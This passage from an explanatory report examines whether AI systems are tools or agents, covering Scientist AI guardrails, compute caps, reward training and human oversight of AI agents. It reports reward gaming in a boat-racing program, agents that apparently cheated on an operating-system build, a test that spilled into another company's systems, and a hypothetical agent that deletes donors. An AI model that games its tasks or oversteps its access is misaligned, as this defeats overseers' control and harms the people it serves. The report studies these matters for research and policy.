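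A predictor could still influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail, so forecasts of a high and a low chance of failure could both come true. A system rewarded for being right could learn to prefer whichever forecast is easier to bring about. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or cannot affect anything. They would also fix the training objective so that it does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world.

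*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper by a team Bengio leads, gives this idea a mathematical form called *consequence-invariance*. A predictor Q has this property if

Q = σQ for every σ in C

where C is a set of transformations that shuffle the consequences of using the predictor's answers and leave everything else equal. In other words, the predictor would give the same answers if those answers led to different results. This is almost the reverse of the causal test, in which the mouse shows that it is an agent by changing its route when the cheese moves.

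The property alone does not make a predictor useful, since a program that answers "50 per cent" to every question also has it. The safety argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) combines the property with honesty. According to the paper, serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, which the training does not encourage. The paper concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is extremely small.

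The researchers now have to show they can meet those conditions. They need to train a real network, with limited computing power, that comes close enough to the ideal predictor and stays accurate about dangerous actions unlike any in its data. Bengio told the Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hoped to prove the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models.

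In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million to do this. In November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail. So the public evidence for Scientist AI still consists mostly of arguments and proofs.

A finished predictor would also leave Karnofsky's second step open. Anyone with access to it could ask which of a thousand actions would most probably make money, and have another program carry out that action. LawZero's design uses separate code, which people can audit, for actions such as searching the web. A guardrail also needs an agent to guard against. The owners of the chemical plant would have design control because they set the limit, but software would exercise the veto over each valve.

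### Keeping three properties apart

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which backs LawZero, would allow AI to act as long as it is limited in some other way. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a very capable question-answering system can be general but passive. He considers both acceptable if people manage them well, but wants governments to prevent systems that have all three properties at the highest level.

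His proposal has four parts:

- **Reporting.** Companies would report the computation they use to train and run models above a certain size.
- **Limits on computing power.** Governments would cap the computation behind any AI system, starting at 10²⁷ basic operations in total and 10²⁰ per second while it runs. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through them.
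- **Liability.** Developers who combine the three properties would be liable for harm without proof of fault. Those who could show that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face ordinary liability.
- **Safety regulation.** Developers of the most capable systems would need a licence, and would have to give numerical guarantees of safety and control before they built them. Aguirre thinks governments will eventually need such rules because liability alone is not the right way to prevent large-scale harm.

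Aguirre acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, a developer could match today's performance after five years with about a hundredth of the computation (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), so the cap would soon prevent very little.

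Aguirre wants any system that does act on its own to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Researchers can prove simple properties of quite short programs, but he admits that extending such proofs to AI itself is very ambitious.

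Narrow systems of the kind Aguirre favours already exist. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, one of the largest language models of 2023. Keeping a general system passive is harder. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because a regulator could approve a passive system that a customer quickly turns into an agent.

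### From advice to action since 2023

ChatGPT could only write text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use other companies' services. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could move a cursor, click and type. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used its own web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. It handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details and was meant to ask before placing an order.

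GitHub Copilot changed in the same way. It began in 2021 by suggesting the next lines of code, which a programmer could accept or ignore. By May 2025, a programmer could assign it a task and leave it to write and test the code in the background. Copilot then submitted its changes for a person to approve. The programmer could still reject the code, but now judged a finished piece of work instead of each suggestion.

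In a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 people in mid-2025, 23 per cent said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39 per cent said it was experimenting with them. In any single business function, such as marketing, no more than 10 per cent said their organisation was expanding its use. The figures are based on employees' reports and don't measure how much work organisations give to agents, so a company that lets one program reset passwords counts the same as one that lets agents run its purchasing.

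Anthropic measured usage more directly by classifying conversations with Claude. It reported in September 2025 that businesses connecting their own software to Claude handed over whole tasks in 77 per cent of cases, compared with about half for people using the chat app. A whole task might be translating a document, so the high figure does not mean that Claude could do anything beyond producing text. It suggests that people are less involved once a company builds a model into its own processes, as expected from Gwern's economic argument.

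The market has therefore mostly developed as he expected. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, says the change made business sense because users want agents. The site, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, campaigns against building superhuman AI, but its explanation fits what the companies have sold. Karnofsky had pictured someone defying conventional wisdom and releasing an agent out of shortsighted greed for power. Instead, ordinary customers wanted help with their code and their shopping, and companies competed to provide it.

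Advisory products still exist, however. Google Maps shows routes to drivers, while Waymo, owned by the same parent company, was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week by the end of 2025. Waymo's cars were allowed to drive themselves only in particular cities, after years of testing and with permits from regulators. Gwern had expected laws and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, as they did with driverless cars.

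Office software faces far fewer such barriers, and a setting often determines whether it stops between Karnofsky's two steps. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks before it runs a command that could change something. But a user can start it with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", and it will then carry out its plans without asking.

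## Language models as a new printing press or a new agent, from 2021

Claude Code, like other AI agents, relies on a model that first learned to continue text people had written. Researchers were arguing about what such models are well before the models could run commands. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models string words together according to how words combined in their training text, without reference to meaning. On this view a language model is more like a printing press than a writer, since any thoughts in its output belong to the people who wrote the training text or to the reader.

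### Models as cultural and social technologies

Bender and Gebru meant the parrot as a criticism. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, offers a later version of the media comparison that treats language models as a major invention, perhaps as important as print. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had been developing the idea for several years, and she wrote the paper with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans.

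A *cultural technology*, in their sense, gives people access to what others have recorded. Writing, print, video and internet search all do this. A *social technology*, such as a market, a bureaucracy or an election, condenses what many people know and want into something simple enough to act on. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less without knowing that a drought abroad caused the increase. The price is a *lossy* summary, meaning it leaves out information that nobody can recover from it.

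Farrell and colleagues argue that large models do both jobs. People fill the internet with text, and training condenses the text into a statistical model. Employees rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust it. When a user makes a request, the model combines the relevant patterns in a new way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the people who rated the answers.

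Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, writes more bluntly that these models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even the kind of goals a thermostat has. Telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks fearing that a language model will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library card catalogue.

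Farrell and colleagues think agents have abilities that these models lack. People and animals perceive a changing world and act on it, build theories of it and revise them as evidence arrives, and set themselves new goals. A language model learns from descriptions of the world. Farrell writes in a post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) that such models "swim in the ocean of human-produced text".

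Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik had tested this difference by asking children, adults and language models to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove for drawing a circle without a compass. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot has a convenient round base to trace. Children and adults usually picked the teapot, and the language models of the time did so less often. Newer models may well do better, and their training text may now include descriptions of the experiment.

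Farrell and colleagues' paper supports the claim that AI is like the mass media, but not the conclusion that humans will keep control of its effects. They observe that cheap print helped bring about the French Revolution, and that central banks watching only a few key variables missed the dangers building up in the housing market before 2008. Libel law, peer review and deposit insurance limited the damage from earlier technologies, but people had to work hard to create them.

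### What the summary leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi developed the social half of the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They use the term *coarse-graining* for a simplified description of something complicated, such as a census category, an inflation figure or a language model. They ask what each one leaves out, and who gains or loses as a result.

Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted wheat into a few grades so that people could buy it without inspecting it. Suppose that the top grade required 95 per cent purity and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sold for 80 cents. A farmer with a bushel that is 99 per cent pure gets $1.00, and a farmer with one that is 91 per cent pure gets 80 cents. The owner of the grain elevator mixes the two bushels to reach exactly 95 per cent purity and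 sells them for $2.00. Farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to organise against a system that seemed merely technical.

A language model discards information too. It is trained to perform well on average, so it tends to do worst on situations that were rare in its training text, often those of small groups. Its internal summaries may not match any human concept. Farrell and Shalizi expect that people may know AI is doing something to them that they don't like and still struggle to describe it. That would weaken collective control, because a parliament cannot easily forbid something that people struggle to describe.

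Shalizi traces the resemblance between institutions and computers to January 1956. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. Simon gave index cards to his wife, his three children, the youngest of whom was nine, and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine when another person called for it, and together they proved the theorems. A group can evidently reach a result that most of its members do not understand. But people had chosen the theorems and written the cards, and Simon could have stopped the work.

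### AI as normal technology

Another defence of the tool view depends more on how technologies spread than on what happens inside a model. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

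Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use those products, and the slow reorganisation of work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's main economic effects to take decades as well, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

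Some evidence from daily life supports their view. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, recalls a man who pointed at a Californian field in 2017 and predicted, presumably wrongly, that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds the way people are adopting generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

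If AI spreads slowly, institutions will have time to respond, but they may not use it. By the time the harms are clear, AI may be too well established to change easily, as Collingridge warned about new technologies.

Critics have mostly accepted the economic argument but attacked the reassurance about danger. *Prospect* magazine's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far harder to understand than electricity was. *AI is not Normal Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, which may be so but is no evidence against the essay. The journalist Derek Thompson has a better objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He doubts that AI is normal where risk is concerned, because new models can have dangerous abilities that even their developers did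 not expect.

In their reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, even though a hospital needs years to reorganise itself around AI. Their case about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how much governments spend to make society resilient, rather than on slow diffusion. They oppose controlling AI as governments control nuclear weapons, because bombs need enriched uranium and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Aguirre, who proposes capping computing power, assumes that specialised chips are such a bottleneck.

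Narayanan and Kapoor have also clarified what would count against their view. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. Both sides therefore accept that recursive self-improvement could be a discontinuity, but they disagree about how likely it is and how suddenly its effects would reach everyone else. Studies of how electricity spread cannot settle that disagreement.

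### Harari's argument and Margaryan's reply

Harari can agree with Farrell and colleagues that culture and institutions are what matter, and his argument starts from there. In the interview with Gardels he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Large numbers of people cooperate by believing shared stories, such as religions, laws and national histories.
2. Earlier media copied or carried these stories, while people composed them and decided which to spread.
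3. AI can compose stories and decide which to spread.
4. So something other than people may come to shape what holds societies together.

He calls the technology "alien intelligence" because it processes information so differently from humans. As evidence that it already makes decisions, he cites bank programs that grant loans and company programs that choose whom to hire.

The claim about composing is plainly true. A language model can write a sermon that nobody has preached, whereas a card catalogue can only lead a reader to an existing one. The claim about deciding is weaker, because banks chose to let programs grant loans and can reverse that choice. Similarly, a new scripture written by a model gains followers only if people, or the ranking algorithms that companies run, bring it to an audience. Harari's second and third steps also assume that composing and deciding go together, but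 a ranking algorithm decides what people see without writing any of it, and a ghostwriter may have no say in what is published.

Margaryan replies that machines currently lack four features that agency requires. These features, taken from the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency, are intentionality, forethought (guiding one's conduct by an imagined future), self-reactiveness (monitoring and correcting that conduct) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and abilities).

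Her claim is partly factual, since she says "currently", and an AI agent that writes software appears to do most of what she lists. It makes a plan, runs a test, detects the failure and revises the plan. Margaryan could answer that this only resembles forethought, because nothing matters to the program and it has made no commitment. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the dispute about inner life, and the program's behaviour is poor evidence about that either way. It also makes her claim much less reassuring, because a badly planned command can destroy a company's database whether or not the planning was genuine.

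Margaryan argues that AI *should* remain under human control, and she doesn't infer from the label "tool" that it is safe. She warns that people may become dependent on their tools and on the logic built into them. She quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined in 1960 that computers would do the routine work "under ultimate human control", but notes that even he admitted people might end up in the loop more to serve the machines than to be served by them.

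### From continuing text to earning rewards

The library picture fits the first stage of training best. In this stage, the model predicts each fragment of text and receives a penalty of −log(p), where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over trillions of fragments.

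A model gets the best possible score by matching what people write, true or false. If seven in ten pages give the same wrong date for a battle, and nothing in a passage shows whether its page is one of them, the best-scoring model gives that date a probability of 0.7.

Reward training uses a different target. The developer sets the model a problem, lets it write many attempts, and has a program or a person score them. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In a common version, which also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, the ideal result is

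new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old habits. Suppose a model answers a puzzle correctly 10 per cent of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.25. The correct answer gets 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 and the wrong ones 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the new probability of a correct answer is 5.46/6.36, or about 86 per cent. The most common answer on the internet has lost to the one that passes the test.

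In a footnote, Shalizi describes this training as tilting the distribution of the text, and he thinks its possibilities are huge. Such training can change a model's output a great deal. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming, without showing it worked solutions at that stage. The model's success rate on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it began to write longer answers and go back over its own steps.

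Researchers disagree about whether training with rewards lets a language model solve problems that the original model could not. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that the original models, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the reward-trained ones. That suggests the training only made existing solutions easier to find. Also in 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it produced solutions that the original had not produced in any of its attempts.

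The finding by Yue and colleagues is weaker evidence about long tasks than it seems. If a proof has 100 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof less than once in a billion billion billion attempts. The proof is "in" the original model only in the sense that the model has this tiny chance of producing it. If training raises the rate for each step to 99 per cent, the model will succeed more than a third of the time.

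Reward training does weaken the comparison of a language model to a library. The model still learns nearly everything from text that people wrote, and people usually choose the tests. But it can earn a reward for an answer that nobody has written or even known. In that respect it resembles Arthur Samuel's checkers program, except that the model is first trained on human writing.

### Whether models produce anything new

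Whether a system originates content is a separate question from whether it has goals. Mathematics is a good place to study the first question because people can check the answers. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. It had done an excellent literature search, as Farrell and colleagues would predict.

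Three months later, in January 2026, evidence pointed the other way. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved another problem on the list, number 728, more or less by itself after some feedback on a first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced the argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle translated it into a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, could verify. Lean can confirm that each step follows, but not that the result is new or that the formal statement is the problem Erdős meant. People had to reconstruct that problem because his wording was faulty. Contributors to the website searched and found no earlier proof, although they found similar results with similar methods. This was an early and fairly modest case, and companies have claimed larger ones since.

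An earlier system shows how a model that learned from old text can help find something new. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program. Other software tests each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best-known general method, from 1969, needs 49. Anyone can check the result by working it out. The language models may only have recombined what programmers had written, but the tests kept the combinations that worked. The tests supplied the contact with the world that Gopnik and her co-authors say models lack.

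Claims about software are bigger and often less carefully checked. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that simple operating systems are a common student project with plenty of public examples. Google did not report checking for copied code, and it did not release the code or the records of the run, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents wrote original code, recombined existing code or copied it.

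Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. The figure does not measure how original that work is, since most programming consists of adapting familiar solutions.

Independent judges were less impressed by AI's attempts at research. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 study, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In its two cases, agents worked on questions from research papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models.

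The claim that models only transmit existing knowledge is therefore too strong, at least for systems that can test their ideas. The evidence against it is best where a proof checker or a test can confirm success, and much weaker where an expert has to judge whether a question was worth asking.

### Goals, and ends of their own

Shalizi's denial that language models have goals is most plausible for a model that writes one reply and stops. An AI agent sees the results of its actions. If it learns that a command that used to copy files now deletes them, it will normally choose another command without being retrained. By the causal test, it is therefore an agent in the thin sense, and unlike the thermostat, it qualifies without help from its designers.

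Google disclosed that in an earlier run of the operating-system project, the agents had appeared to cheat, after which its engineers added safeguards and started again. A catalogue can contain errors, but it can't look for a way around a task, as these agents seem to have done. Clark and Amodei's boat-racing program had also found a way around its task.

AI agents pursue goals unreliably, however. Farrell and Shalizi stress that developers optimise a model's weights during training, but that the finished model is not itself an optimiser. They cite research from 2026 which found that models become more of a "hot mess" the longer they reason, so that their mistakes look more like confusion than the steady pursuit of a wrong aim. This is some reassurance to people who fear a machine with a secret plan, but a confused program can still do harm if it has access to something like a bank account.

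To have ends of its own, a system would need aims that nobody gave it and that persist when the user's instructions, the rewards and the surroundings change. The evidence for such aims is much weaker. In an incident covered by Scientific American, a test at OpenAI spilled over into another company's systems, but the agents were still working on a task people had set. Training can also leave a model with tendencies its developers did not intend, but such a tendency may be only a bad habit rather than an aim. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle set its own goals some day, since human brains do.

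Many purposes that seem to belong to a model belong to its developer. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent does so because engineers trained it to, and it will refuse in much the same way whoever asks. It is not serving the user's purpose, so it is not quite the user's tool, but its refusal gives no reason to think it has ends of its own. When a chatbot refuses a request, company policy is probably a likelier explanation than the chatbot having a will of its own.

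### Who gains from each label

Companies that sell AI can advertise it as an agent that does an employee's job, then describe it in the terms of service as a tool whose output the customer must check. The word "agent", which Harari uses as a warning, also need not suggest lost control to a buyer. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicting that managers would say "jump" and that up to millions of agents would say "how high?" He was promising managers more control than any human staff had given them.

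Forecasts about agents can influence policy before the agents exist. Farrell and Shalizi report that one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut American federal agencies, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AI would match human abilities in general by 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of the jobs anyway. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim that this belief alone caused the cuts.

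Authors' claim to payment also depends on the comparison with a library. Farrell and colleagues describe an old conflict between people who produce information and people who distribute it, since each side wants the other to work cheaply. Authors have a good claim to payment if a language model is a new way of distributing their writing, but a weaker one if it learns from books as a reader does. Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about the comparison with a reader in the same week of June 2025. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared training a model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected that comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works. Both companies won on the use of books for training, though Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies.

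Critics of the industry benefit from the words they choose, since "tool" keeps attention on the companies and "agent" lets them argue that the matter is urgent. Margaryan associates talk of AI as a rival to humanity with philosophies that have strong backing in the technology sector, which suggests that some alarm serves the industry's interests. Researchers who prefer "social technology" also gain, because the term makes social scientists essential to understanding AI. Farrell remarks in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, also distrusts the word "normal" and examines it as rhetoric in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). These interests don't show that any of the descriptions are wrong.

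Whether regulators see AI as a normal technology or an agent can suggest which powers they should use. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss each other's work, takes "normal" to mean that governments can control AI through their ordinary processes, without treating it as unprecedented. That would favour consumer protection, product liability and anti-discrimination law. Officials who see AI as an unpredictable agent have more reason to require licences and tests before release. The European Union's AI Act uses neither term in its basic definition, which covers any machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Most of a company's duties under the Act depend on what the system is for and how much harm it could do.

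## AI agents at work, and whether people can steer and stop them, from 2023

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, remember that they may be trusting it too much, and override its output. They must also be able to halt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

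The European Union had planned to apply these rules to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An AI agent that books travel or writes software would usually fall outside Article 14.

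Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that Article 14 requires a way to stop a system but doesn't specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, or what follows if it comes too late. He also shows how little a stop button can achieve by itself. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which required no expertise or permission to use, and he died ten days later. Someone overseeing an AI agent may also have a stop button, but they will usually find it much harder to see that anything is wrong.

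### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and lawyers who debate autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control" over them. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase, and they proposed two conditions that apply to any automated system:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
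- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Tracking resembles the causal test of agency, except that the system's behavior must respond to changes in people's reasons rather than to changes in the effects of its actions. The program in the boat-racing game could pass the causal test without tracking its designers' reasons. If the designers had moved the targets, it would have learned with further training to circle somewhere else, but their wish for it to finish the race did not affect its behavior.

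A system can also get the right answers by relying on an accidental clue. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good test results are therefore not enough unless the tests include cases where the accidental clue leads to the wrong answer.

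Suppose the manager of a small museum asks an AI agent to shorten the museum's mailing list because the email service charges for each name. The agent deletes the names of 3,000 people who have opened nothing for two years, including forty elderly donors who ignore email but send a cheque every Christmas. The manager wanted to save money, but she also wanted to keep her donors, and would have said so if asked. The agent would have tracked her reasons if it had compared the list with the donation records and then kept the forty names or asked about them. If it would have deleted the same names whether or not they belonged to donors, it did not track her reasons, even though it carried out her request exactly.

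Tracing can fail in the same example. The manager knows who the donors are, but she may not realise that permission to edit the list lets the agent delete names permanently. An engineer at the company that sells the agent knows this but has never heard of the museum. If neither is in a position to understand both the agent and its likely effects, nobody meets the tracing condition. The museum could easily fix this by explaining the permissions to the manager before she starts, or by letting the agent archive names but not delete them.

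Neither condition requires the manager to approve each deletion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under meaningful human control when it responds to the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its operator, so their definition is closer to design control than to act-level control. It also leaves people with the hard question of whose reasons are relevant. If a donor wants the museum to forget her and the manager wants to keep her on the list, the system cannot satisfy both, however well it tracks their reasons.

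### How well people supervise machines

If an agent doesn't track its user's reasons reliably, someone can check its work, but such checking often disappoints. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, she argued, but they leave the operators whatever they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. The operators then get little practice at the job they will have to do in an emergency. She also cited evidence that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff are badly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right.

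Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, but other researchers have found similar problems elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object.

Her point about better decisions now has a good deal of experimental support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever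 did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

Two tasks from the same set of experiments show how this can happen. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than the human alone when the human was stronger (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

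In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is what people usually mean by humans having the final say. This arrangement seems to work worst where the AI is strongest. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference, which weakens the hope that better-informed overseers will solve the problem.

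The results do not show that people should give up their veto. About 85 per cent of the measurements came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. Results were better in tasks in which people created something, although the average gain (*g* = 0.19) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare disasters. An overseer who makes a system slightly worse on most days may still be worth having if she stays attentive enough to prevent one catastrophe.

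*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied whether people check an AI's reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 participants attempted puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some of the puzzles wrongly. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46 per cent right. People with it got 71 per cent right when its answers were correct and 31 per cent when they were wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about four times in five.

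Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer without working out their own. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after mistakes. In the last experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent, so they still accepted most of it. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI's answers sound confident and rarely acknowledge that a subject is outside its area. But trusting the chatbot was not necessarily foolish, since participants didn't know that anyone had tampered with it, and ordinary chatbots are right about many such puzzles. The experiments show what people do when a usually reliable adviser fails, which is when an overseer is needed.

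### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents ask people to approve actions as well as answers, and they can ask very often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's permission requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of the requests.

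That figure alone does not prove that people approve requests without reading them, since most commands are harmless. A test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The programmer Simon Willison writes that partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The website Hyrax reports that the refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A *classifier*, a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

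Anthropic has since made this classifier the default reviewer for individual subscribers and small teams. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because people get more out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask. Paid testers may also be less careful than programmers whose own files are at risk. But the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is probably too wide for these objections to explain fully. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and a user who relies on it has handed control over individual actions to a second program.

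People seem to supervise agents much better when they have a real choice to make. The same users who approved nearly every command rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, because they had moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains. This can work well while an agent is still writing a program, but not after it has sent an email.

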